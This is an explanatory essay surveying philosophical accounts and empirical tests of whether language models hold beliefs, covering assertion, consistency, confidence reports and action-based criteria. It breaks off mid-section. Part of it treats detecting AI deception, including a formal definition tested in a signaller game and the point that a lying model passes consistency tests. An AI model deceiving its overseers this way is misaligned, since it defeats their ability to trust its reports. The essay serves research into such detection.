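# How to test whether a language model believes something, and what its refusal to act at high stakes shows

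## What does it mean to say that a language model believes something?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Researchers who study these models often say that a model believes something, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that someone is testing it. Lying is usually defined as asserting what one believes to be false, so judging whether a model lied requires some view of what it believed. Philosophers disagree about whether the word "believes" applies to language models at all. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a debate in which some people credit the models with human-like cognitive capacities and others see only shallow pattern matching.

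Suppose a company gives an assistant built on a language model access to a customer database. An engineer asks whether last night's backup is complete, and the assistant says it is. The engineer then tells it to delete the original to free up space. The assistant declines and asks for a person to check the backup first. Its answer suggests that it believes the backup is complete, while its refusal suggests that it may not. But a careful human administrator might answer and refuse in the same way, and nobody would doubt that she believed what she said.

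### What would hold the belief

Before asking whether "the assistant" believes something, it helps to know what "the assistant" refers to. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how the program works. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. They first adjust the weights until the program predicts a huge body of existing text well. Then, in fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the program's responses, and the developers train it to give more responses like the highly rated ones.

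If a language model believes something, the believer could be its weights, a running instance (the model as it works through a single conversation), or the character the model presents, usually a polite and helpful assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews philosophers' arguments over which of these, if any, has a mind.

The weights are a poor candidate for the thing that holds the belief. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a model in this sense is an abstract object, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently across contexts for any single set of beliefs to fit it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree with him on the last point. A simpler objection, from the backup case, is that training ended before last night's backup ran, so the weights can contain nothing about it, though they may contain information about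 the capital of France.

A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, since one conversation may run partly in New York and partly in Texas, on machines that are also serving many other conversations. That leaves something tied to the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours what he calls a thread, which continues even if the company swaps one model for another halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the single instance. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. A new model cannot use its predecessor's store and has to build its own from the transcript. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a model writing a rhyming line had an internal state for the final word "rabbit" before it began the line. A replacement model that took over after "His hunger" might well end the line with "habit".

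The case for attributing beliefs to the character rests on consistency. When a model drifts out of its usual character, which can happen during a long conversation or after a little unusual training, what it says about itself and the world changes. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which even the internal signal that marks a claim as true or false depended on the character. They also cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues that found much less of this when a model only played a historical figure. So a temporary role probably leaves most of what the model represents as true unchanged, while a deeper change of character may not. Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the instance and the character, and the evidence does not settle the question.

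The bearer of the belief does matter for testing, though. Suppose an evaluator collects the assertion in one conversation and the refusal in another, under different instructions. The two results may then belong to different bearers, so a mismatch between them need not mean that either bearer is inconsistent. In the backup case, both results come from the same character in the same conversation, so the mismatch needs explaining.

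### Credence, outright belief and acceptance

"Believes" also runs together several states that philosophers keep apart.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone who takes an umbrella because the sky is grey might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. A credence is different from a belief about chances. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that being 99 percent confident that Paris is in France is not the same as believing there is a 99 percent chance that it is. According to probabilism, credences should obey the rules of probability, so someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain should have a credence of 0.4 that it won't.

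Outright belief is the all-or-nothing state of taking a proposition to be true. For example, a man who leaves the house at half past eight to catch a nine o'clock train takes it to be true that the train leaves at nine, without assigning a probability to it.

To accept a proposition is to treat it as true when making a particular decision, whether or not one believes it. For example, a person who has just unloaded a gun still handles it as though it were loaded. When deciding where to point it, she accepts that it is loaded, although she believes it isn't.

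With these in hand, the backup case has more possible answers than yes and no. The assistant might believe outright that the backup is complete and still not accept it as a premise for deleting the only other copy. Or it might have a fairly high credence and no outright belief. (Whether a large enough possible loss can itself take away an outright belief is something on which philosophers' theories differ.)

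### What belief is, on three accounts

Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains belief in terms of some mixture of internal representations and dispositions to act. The mixture varies from theory to theory, and so does what would count as evidence of belief.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that stands for it, combines with other states in reasoning, and helps to cause what the system does. Carrying information is not enough. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, as Hofweber and colleagues remark, but the snow knows nothing about the animals. In the backup case, a representationalist would search the network for a state that corresponds to the backup's being complete, then check whether changing that state changes both the answer and what the assistant does next.

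Something like the first half of this search has worked in simpler settings. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers then trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the network's internal activity, and these classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein take this and similar findings as strong evidence that language models represent the world. They are much less sure that the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to have beliefs and desires.

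Dispositionalists hold that whether a system believes something does not depend on its internal structure. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended an account on which believing that the backup is complete means being disposed to act, reason and feel as someone who believes it typically would. Such a person says so when asked, tells a colleague that there is no need to run it again, infers that yesterday's orders are in the copy, and is surprised when a table turns out to be missing. Testing for belief therefore takes many small checks. A system that passes some and fails others may match the profile only in part, with no further hidden fact about whether it "really" believes. The refusal to delete is weaker evidence of a failed check than it looks, because many cautious people who believe that a backup is complete would also refuse. Feeling is harder to check, because nobody knows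 whether a language model feels anything. If belief requires feeling, then whether a model believes something is as difficult a question as whether it is conscious.

Interpretationists take what Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. In Goldstein and Lederman's version, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Because this view attributes beliefs and desires together, more than one combination can predict the assistant's refusal. The assistant may doubt the backup, or it may believe the backup is complete and want very much to avoid an irreversible loss.

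Goldstein and Lederman suggest that assistants generally want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and beyond that pursue whatever goals the prompt gives them. If so, that favours the second package, because an honest assistant would not have vouched for a backup it doubted, and a harmless one would hesitate to delete. But one refusal is not enough to show which package is right. An assistant that doubts the backup should also show it in other situations, for instance by warning the next person who plans to rely on the copy, even when nobody has proposed deleting anything.

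### Is a language model the kind of thing that can believe?

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan says he thinks that a bare language model does not believe anything. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will produce "Neil Armstrong", but on his description it is working out which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. It does the same with a sentence about Frodo Baggins or with "Twinkle twinkle", although the Moon completion is true of the real world, the Frodo one is true in a novel, and the nursery rhyme is barely about anything. So knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, Shanahan says, someone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle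 little, which makes no sense.

Shanahan argues that a bare language model has no beliefs about our world because it has no access to a world against which to check its words. Nothing counts as a belief about our world, he says, without the "ability to update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world". He holds this view even if a model, in learning to predict text, develops inner mechanisms that might seem to deserve the name of belief. An encyclopedia also contains knowledge without knowing anything.

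Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the larger system that contains it. He allows that one can sensibly ask whether the whole system has beliefs, though he thinks a simple question-answering program has none. The later journal version, *Talking about Large Language Models*, adds that the concept of belief applies increasingly well as models become parts of more complex systems, especially ones that use tools. The assistant in the backup case is such a system. If it reads the server's log before answering, and changes its answer when a table is missing, it does something close to what Shanahan asks for with respect to the proposition in question. His objection applies almost unchanged if the assistant says "complete" without looking. He would probably want more even from an assistant that checks the log, since he also stresses that people learn language by sharing a world with other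 speakers, which tool use does not provide.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that language models could have beliefs, but they concede that a model that has only learned to predict text has none. On their account, a state is a belief only if it has to meet the standard of truth. If I falsely believe that I am head chef at a French restaurant, my belief is mistaken, whereas nothing is wrong with merely imagining it. A model that has only learned to predict text may have built up a detailed picture of the world, but that picture is there to help with prediction. A false picture would therefore serve the model better if it predicted the text better.

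They think fine-tuning can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states because they help make answers truthful, so truth becomes part of those states' function. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for its accuracy, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models "might well have beliefs".

Shanahan also considered fine-tuning and thought it changed little, because the program still produces likely words, only now of the sort that raters approve of. The disagreement is thus over whether approval is close enough to truth. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can only reward what they themselves take to be true. This is a weakness where raters cannot check, since a rater with no access to the server will like a confident "yes, it is complete" just as much when it is false. But it cannot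 be decisive, because children also learn from adults who are sometimes wrong, and they end up with beliefs.

### Testing without settling the dispute

Both sides' conditions concern what must be in place before we can ascribe any belief at all, so neither is a test of whether a given system believes a particular thing. A researcher who wants to know about the backup needs a way to proceed while that argument continues, and Chalmers offers one.

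Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" for cases where one can interpret a system's behaviour, under a suitable scheme of interpretation, as that of a believer (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers's definition leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He grants that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

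Congdon finds the term useful, but only to a point. A model's quasi-beliefs change at once if it is told to play a villain, so he thinks the term describes a prediction fitted to its context, not a psychological state. His objection has some merit, and it is a reason to check whether a result holds when the wording or setting changes. Interpreting a model as believing something requires a core of consistent behaviour, and experiments can test whether a particular model has one about a particular proposition.

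Such an experiment needs an operational criterion, which is a rule that says which observable results count for or against attributing a belief. Hofweber and colleagues provide an example. Ask a model "Is it the case that *p*?", where *p* is any proposition. Add up the probabilities that it gives to all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and call the total *as(p)*. Do the same for the ways of dissenting and call that *ds(p)*. The model's credence in *p* is then

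*cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))*

If assent has probability 0.6, dissent 0.2, and evasive replies 0.2, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The division removes the evasive replies, which would otherwise make the model look less confident than it is. The rule is exact, and anyone with access to the probabilities can apply it. However, Hofweber and colleagues say that it captures only "revealed belief" and will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

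That limit shows why a criterion for belief must not double as a definition. A definition fixes what belief is, whereas a criterion picks out evidence for it, and that evidence can mislead, as a fever can mislead a doctor who is looking for an infection. Suppose someone defined a model's belief as whatever it assents to. The model could then never assent to something it disbelieves, so lying would be impossible by definition. Suppose instead that someone defined belief as whatever the model will act on. The assistant that declined to delete the original would then lack the belief that the backup is complete, even if it was only being careful.

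This holds even for an interpretationist, who thinks behaviour is the only basis for attributing beliefs. On that view, a system's beliefs are determined by the whole pattern of what it does and would do, including in situations nobody has tried. A single answer and a single refusal are two small samples from that pattern.

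## Does a model believe what it asserts?

The simplest way to find out what people believe is to ask them. The assertion test applies the same method to a language model. If we ask the model whether *p* and it says that *p*, we conclude that it believes *p*. In the backup case, the assistant said that the backup was complete, so by this test it believed that the backup was complete, and its refusal to delete the original does not affect the result.

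Few people would rely much on one answer, so researchers also ask again in different words, check whether the model accepts what its answer implies, show it new evidence, and argue with it. But it helps to understand first why an answer should count as evidence of belief at all, because we can then recognize when it doesn't.

### Why an assertion is evidence of belief

To assert something is to claim that it is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Gottlob Frege held that an assertion is the outward sign of a judgment, and that to judge is to go from entertaining a thought to acknowledging it as true. Someone who says "if it is raining, I'll take the bus" says the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. J. L. Austin classed a lie as an insincere assertion, much like a promise that the speaker doesn't intend to keep.

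The connection between assertion and belief is clearest in a sentence that puzzled the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves may well be true, since it often rains without my knowing, yet I cannot sensibly assert them together. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a speaker who asserts the first half represents herself as believing it, then denies that belief in the second. The sentence isn't odd if she is only reading it aloud, because she isn't vouching for what it says.

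Philosophers disagree about the exact rule for assertion. In the debate that PhilPapers' *norms of assertion* summarises, many hold that one should assert only what one knows, while others require justified or reasonable belief, or only that the assertion be true. Belief matters even under the last rule, because a speaker who tries to say only true things has to rely on what she believes.

But all of this concerns sincere assertion, which means saying what one believes. To infer a belief from an answer, a tester therefore needs a separate reason to think the answer is sincere. We usually have such a reason with people, because we know what they would gain by lying and how they have behaved before.

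Philosophers also disagree about whether a model can assert anything. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes, so a system that cannot decide or believe cannot assert. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find some merit in both sides and propose a middle category of "proto-assertion", drawing on how assertion develops. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests the term "quasi-assertion" for those who accept the conceptual objection, and adds that it may make no theoretical difference whether the state behind the words is strictly a belief. The choice of term matters little for testing, because an answer can be evidence about a system's state whether or not it counts as an assertion, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

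### Do models know the rule?

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models have learned the rule behind Moore's sentence. They gave 12 models (eleven with downloadable weights, plus Claude Haiku 5.5) sentences built from 200 propositions such as "The side gate is closed". Each proposition appeared in a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ending "but that's okay", and a flat contradiction ending "but it isn't". The models had to imagine that a speaker called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and answer whether it made sense.

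Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentence made little difference. But when Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a school worksheet and then added her own comment, acceptance of the same Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points in models that reasoned before answering, and by 40 points without reasoning. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting or reading.

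The researchers then looked at where these judgments come from. They had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various things in each of 12 situations, which gives the model's picture of a speaker. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and had it rate how likely Robin was to be in each situation, which gives its picture of a listener. A listener who reasoned about the speaker would consider only the situations where that speaker would have said the sentence.

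As speakers, most models followed a belief norm, on which one asserts only what one believes. One situation resembles that of a woman who has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Nearly all the models allowed Robin to say, against her evidence, that it is *not* safe. Most of them also ruled out her saying that it is safe but she doesn't believe it, which a norm based on evidence would permit. (One family, K2, fitted the evidence norm about as well when it reasoned.)

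As listeners, the models mostly failed to use this norm. On hearing the Moorean sentence, many judged that Robin might well be in the walkway situation, although as speakers they would never have said it there. Depending on the model family, listeners accepted between 2 and 34 percent of the situations that the same model had ruled out as a speaker. With reasoning switched on, they accepted between 27 and 58 percent. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of cases and often applied a remembered rule about such sentences, which may explain these results. Zheng and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not match the computation behind an answer.

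Every question in this study was about Robin, so it gives good evidence that models have information about how assertion and belief are related, but no direct evidence that their own assertions express beliefs. A practised liar also knows how the two are related. The study does weaken the case for adding a follow-up question to the assertion test, in which a model that has just said *p* is asked whether it believes *p*. A model that has learned that "*p*, but I don't believe it" is a bad sentence may well answer yes whether or not it has the belief.

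### What breaks the link

If an evaluator tells a model to play a doctor in 1840, the model may well say that bad air causes cholera. It is in much the same position as Robin with her worksheet, and nobody should attribute the belief to it. Explicit role-play is easy to spot, but it is harder to tell how much of a model's ordinary assistant manner is also a role, since that manner came from training too.

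Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Suppose the engineer asks, "The backup finished all right, didn't it?" and the assistant says yes. If it would have said no to a colleague who sounded worried, its answer is a response to the engineer's hopes and is weak evidence about the backup. Neutral questions help, and MASK, a benchmark for lying, relies on them to establish what a model believes.

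Trained phrasing is harder to get around. Developers reward models for answering certain questions in certain ways, and a model that says "I'm about 90 percent sure" may have learned when people say such things without having any corresponding degree of confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, cite a remark by Lin and colleagues that a model could give well-calibrated figures simply by imitating a well-calibrated person. (Figures are well calibrated if, for instance, 80 percent of the claims given 80 percent turn out to be true.)

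### Asking again in other words

If a model's answer depends on how the question was worded, it probably doesn't reflect a belief about the subject of the question. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to turn this and related ideas into measurements of belief. The researchers trained models of about 100 million weights, tiny by today's standards, to answer questions or to judge claims true or false, and ran their measurements on these models.

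One of their tests asked which team a player plays for, and then which team he is associated with. On pairs like this, the models gave the same answer 69.5 percent of the time. On a second set of questions, about facts such as the awards a person has received, their two answers matched only 25.8 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates their inconsistency, since someone may have received several awards and a model could name a different one each time. On the first set, the models repeated their original answer 91.8 percent of the time when it was correct, but only 61.4 percent of the time when it was wrong. Many of the wrong answers were presumably guesses that didn't reflect a settled belief.

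In a more recent version, *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) kept each question the same but put a related, irrelevant sentence before it. For example, before asking which record a singer released in 2019, they remarked that an artist might release a record in any year of a career. They sampled 30 answers with the added sentences and 30 without, and scored how far the two sets differed. The study covered 26 models, 16 of them on all six sets of questions.

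The researchers tested how well the score separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On short factual questions, their method reached 0.82, compared with 0.77 for agreement across paraphrases and 0.49 for the models' own statements of confidence. On a set of school statistics problems, even the new method reached only 0.60.

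Correctness is a poor measure of belief, since a model might be consistently and sincerely wrong. A model that lies consistently also passes these tests as well as an honest one. Agreement across wordings does show that the model's answer is stable and needs explaining. Disagreement is stronger evidence, because if the assistant calls the backup complete or incomplete depending on an irrelevant remark, the assertion test has no single answer to work with.

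### What follows from the answer

Beliefs are also logically connected. Someone who believes that a viper is a vertebrate, and knows that vertebrates have brains, should agree that a viper has a brain. Hase and colleagues found that when their models correctly classified a claim like "a viper is a vertebrate", they also classified the implied claim correctly 85.6 percent of the time.

They then tested the reverse inference. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate, but the models did so only 16.5 percent of the time. The two results are consistent with the models having learned many true sentences separately. Such a model would usually get both the claim and its consequence right without connecting them, and getting the consequence wrong would not lead it to revise the claim.

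Wu and colleagues point to a similar failure, the reversal curse, which Berglund and others reported in 2024. A model with this failure learns that A is B but does not produce the fact that B is A. People make mistakes like these too. Hase and colleagues observe that under a strict enough standard of consistency, much of what people earnestly tell one another would not count as belief. They therefore kept speaking of beliefs, but concluded that their models had the qualities of believers only to a limited extent. That seems reasonable, because a model can believe something and still miss one of its consequences. But if it draws no consequences from an answer, it is hard to tell whether it believes the answer or is only reciting it.

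### New evidence and mere pressure

A believer should also change her mind when the facts require it. Hase and colleagues include sensitivity to new information among their conditions for belief, but they "update" a belief by editing the model's weights until it gives a different answer, which is not much like persuading it. Even with their best method, correcting an answer about a person changed the model's answer to an unrelated question about the same person more than half the time. When the researchers mapped which answers changed along with which others, they could see no reason for most of the connections.

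Testers can give a present-day assistant evidence by adding it to the conversation. If the assistant has said that a backup is complete and a tester shows it a server log in which a table is missing, it should withdraw that claim and anything it concluded from it. A proper test also needs a comparison, in which the assistant sees a similar log from another server and should keep its answer. Without this comparison, a change of answer proves little, because models sometimes change their answers when someone adds irrelevant text. Wu and colleagues mention work on this under the name "context hijacking".

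The last repair is to test how the model responds when a user disagrees without offering evidence. If the model abandons its answer when asked "Are you sure?", either it barely believed the answer or it has learned to give in. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes a way to predict which answers are fragile.

They begin with two ideas from philosophy. On the Lockean thesis, to believe something outright is to have a credence in it above some threshold. Hannes Leitgeb's Humean thesis is stricter and requires the credence to stay above the threshold when one supposes any other proposition that one does not reject. Suppose a model is as confident that Oslo is in Norway as it is that Paris is in France, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, though the two look equally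 strong. Dies and colleagues turn this into a matter of degree. Where *t* is the threshold and *x* ranges over the other propositions that the model does not reject,

*stability of P = (number of x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of x)*

If a model does not reject 200 other propositions, and it still believes *P* when supposing any one of 150 of them, the stability of *P* is 0.75.

To get the probabilities without asking the model, Dies and colleagues trained probes on its internal activity to sort statements into true, false and neither. They then applied the same technique to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe sorts as true. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, typical stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.71 for what drugs treat, and 0.74 for what words mean.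 The strength of a model's belief alone accounted for less than half of the variation in the belief's stability.

To test whether the measure predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs of about equal strength but different stability. For each belief, the model judged a statement true or false and then faced three rounds of disagreement from a user. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 10 of the 12 models in each of the three subjects, or 30 of the 36 cases. But the differences were small, typically between one and three percentage points a round, and in 24 of the 36 cases the confidence interval included zero. Movement also included any rise or fall in the probability of the model's first answer, so more movement did not necessarily mean the model was closer to giving in.

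The direction is consistent enough to take seriously, but the measure is not yet precise enough to show whether a particular model holds a particular belief. Most statements about where cities are located are unrelated to one another, so part of the score probably reflects how easily irrelevant text disturbs the probe. Dies and colleagues point out that stability isn't always good, since a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would score very well.

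### Asking how sure it is

The engineer might have asked the assistant how confident it was that the backup was complete. Researchers often treat the answer to such a question as the model's credence. Keeling and Street make three claims about this practice.

When scientists say that a model is 75 percent confident of something, they generally mean it literally. Many of them want to build honest models, and a model can be honest only if reporting its own confidence differs from imitating someone else's.

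Their second claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Either credences or patterns in language that help to predict the next word might best explain abilities such as finding one's way around a simulated building. Probes can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, but the states they read might not be belief-like, or might not come in degrees.

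The third claim matters most for the assertion test. Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street argue, the usual methods may fail to track them. A reported figure is the result of a random draw from the words that the model might have produced, so any single report could be wrong by chance. The obvious remedy is to ask a hundred times and see where the answers cluster. How tightly they cluster, however, depends partly on a setting that the user chooses, called the temperature. If the network gives possible next word *k* the score *x_k*, its probability is

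*p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)*

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all the words. Take two words with scores of 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the first has a probability of 0.73. At 0.5 this rises to 0.88, and at 2 it falls to 0.62, though nothing about the model has changed. Keeling and Street allow that one could fix the temperature at its value in training and draw from every possible word. They still see no account of why the spread of answers should then match the model's credence.

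Keeling and Street also don't think one can read a model's credence directly off its probabilities. Among the rules they reject is the formula Hofweber and colleagues use, which divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. It leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the question just as much as "yes" does. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "probably" 12 percent, there is no obvious way to combine them. The probabilities also change when someone rewords the question. These are good reasons to distrust the exact number, but weaker reasons to distrust a large difference, say between 0.95 and 0.55, that remains after rewording.

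In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) investigated what the reported figures track. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then separately rated its confidence in the answer. In the second phase, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would show it to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Nothing in the first phase mentioned this choice. Kumaran tested eight models, four of which reasoned at length before answering.

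Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would commit than of whether its answer was right. The average difference in AUROC was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording. Kumaran compared stated confidence with the probability that a model had given to the option it chose. In the four models that did not reason at length, this probability predicted correctness and commitment about equally well.

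Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only a rough estimate of being right. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict abstention very well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence whatever it had in common with the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to stand by the answer, though it also carries some information about correctness.

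This does not prove Keeling and Street's worry right, because a credence can be mistaken. A person with a false conviction will report high confidence, stand by the answer and be wrong, and a model with ill-founded credences would do the same. But so would a model that was merely disposed to stick to certain answers. Its stated confidence might express acceptance, as defined earlier, rather than credence, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

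Committing also had no downside for the models. If the assistant had said it was 95 percent confident in the backup, Kumaran's results would give reason to expect it to repeat its answer to the engineer, but much less reason to expect it to delete the original.

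## Does a model believe what it acts on?

We often judge what people believe by what they do. If a man says the ice on a lake is thick enough to walk on but then walks around the lake, we suspect he doesn't quite believe it. The action test applies this reasoning to language models. We attribute a belief to a model when it acts as if the belief were true. Unlike the assertion test, the action test doesn't depend on the model's sincerity, so it appeals to people who study deception.

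That field has often left its terms loose. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 percent gave no formal definition of deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition precise enough for a computer to check. To deceive, on their account, is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself, so they need a definition of belief first. They take it from earlier work by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli. An agent believes a proposition if

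1. it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Both conditions are necessary, and neither refers to what the agent says or what is inside it. A simple program that deletes the original database at two o'clock every morning acts as though it had observed that the backup is complete. But it would also delete the original if the backup had failed, so it has no belief about the backup.

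### The attack-or-retreat game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack.

The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack. It also earns 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

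Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A strong signaller should then defend, which earns it all 3 points. A weak signaller should defend too, because it earns 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it defends and avoids the attack. Since both types defend, the target learns nothing from seeing a signaller do so. It still thinks the signaller is strong with probability 0.9, so it earns 0.9 points on average by leaving the signaller alone and 0.1 by attacking. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

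Suppose the signaller is weak. It defends, and the target leaves it alone. The target would also have left it alone if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller caused this belief on purpose, since it would have retreated if the target were never going to attack. The signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong, so it has deceived the target.

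Because each step depends only on what the players do or would do, a program can check every possible case. Sahbane and colleagues ran such a check during training and rejected any deceptive strategy. The signaller learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak. They call their games simplistic and warn that checking every case might be impractical in larger ones. An evaluator can at least give a language model the same task with three different prompts, one that leaves the proposition open, one that establishes it and one that rules it out, and compare what the model does.

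### When an action reveals nothing

The definition strangely implies that the signaller has no belief about its own type, even though it has just observed that it is weak. This is because it would also have defended if it had observed that it was strong.

It is more sensible to conclude that this game cannot reveal the signaller's belief, because an action is evidence of a belief only if the agent would have acted differently without it. In a modified game where the target cannot attack, a weak signaller earns 3 points by retreating and 2 by defending, while a strong one earns 2 by retreating and 3 by defending. The signaller's choice now depends on its type, so under the definition it has a correct belief. The signaller has the same information in both games, so failing the test in one task does not show that an agent lacks the belief.

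The definition also ignores degrees of confidence. The target would leave the signaller alone whether it was 51 or 90 percent confident that the signaller is strong. The result can vary with the task too. An assistant that won't delete the original may fail the test for believing that the backup is complete, yet pass it in a task where less depends on whether it is.

Real models often behave like the program that deletes at two o'clock. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three models with 12 to 14 billion weights play five small games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, a near-optimal player would have changed its action with the situation, and they could test whether the model did too. In 10 of the 38, the model's action never changed.

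If a model always bets, some of its bets will fit what it says about the opponent's card, but only by luck. Kingston and colleagues therefore compared the models with chance. The model's action was a best response to its stated belief 39 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 36 to 38 percent for a player choosing at random. Where the model's action mostly did respond to the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points below it. Some of the rigidity came from how the researchers ran the models. When they allowed a little randomness in the choice of words, the number of combinations with a completely constant action fell from 16 to 5, out of 46 that they could test.

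### One action fits many beliefs

Even an action that does vary depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. So any single action, like the refusal to delete the original, fits more than one combination of belief and desire.

Take the target again. Let *p* be its credence that the signaller is strong, *s* the value it places on sparing a strong signaller, and *w* the value it places on attacking a weak one. It leaves the signaller alone if

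*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

In the game as described, *s* and *w* are both 1, so leaving the signaller alone implies that *p* is above 0.5. But if the target cares five times as much about sparing the strong, it will leave the signaller alone whenever *p* is above one sixth, even if it thinks the signaller is probably weak. Its restraint is compatible with any *p* above zero, provided it cares enough about sparing the strong.

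*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons an agent may choose badly. It may misunderstand its situation, it may prefer the wrong outcome, or it may understand the situation and prefer the right outcome but fail to act accordingly.

The usual reply is that an evaluator can test more than one action. She can change the evidence while keeping the goal fixed. If the assistant goes ahead after reading a clean server log but stops when the log shows a missing table, its desires presumably didn't change, so the difference comes from what it takes to be true about the backup. She can also vary the task. A target that merely dislikes attacking will spare the signaller, but that dislike gives it no reason to bet money that the signaller is strong. A single belief that explains the restraint, the bet and a choice of allies is a better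 explanation than three separate desires.

This rules out some pairs of belief and desire, but more than one remains possible. The evaluator still has to assume something about what the model wants, for instance that it adopts the goal in its instructions. That assumption is fairly safe for a game played for points, but less safe for an assistant trained to be cautious, which may stay cautious whatever the prompt tells it to maximise.

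### Bets, searches and challenges

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested whether seven models act on their own confidence. The models ranged from small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer systems have since surpassed all of them. The researchers first measured a model's confidence with an ordinary question, then put the model in a situation where that confidence should affect what it does.

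They measured confidence in three ways, using two in each setting: the probability the model gave to "true" rather than "false", the confidence it stated, and the share of 100 fresh answers that agreed with its main answer.

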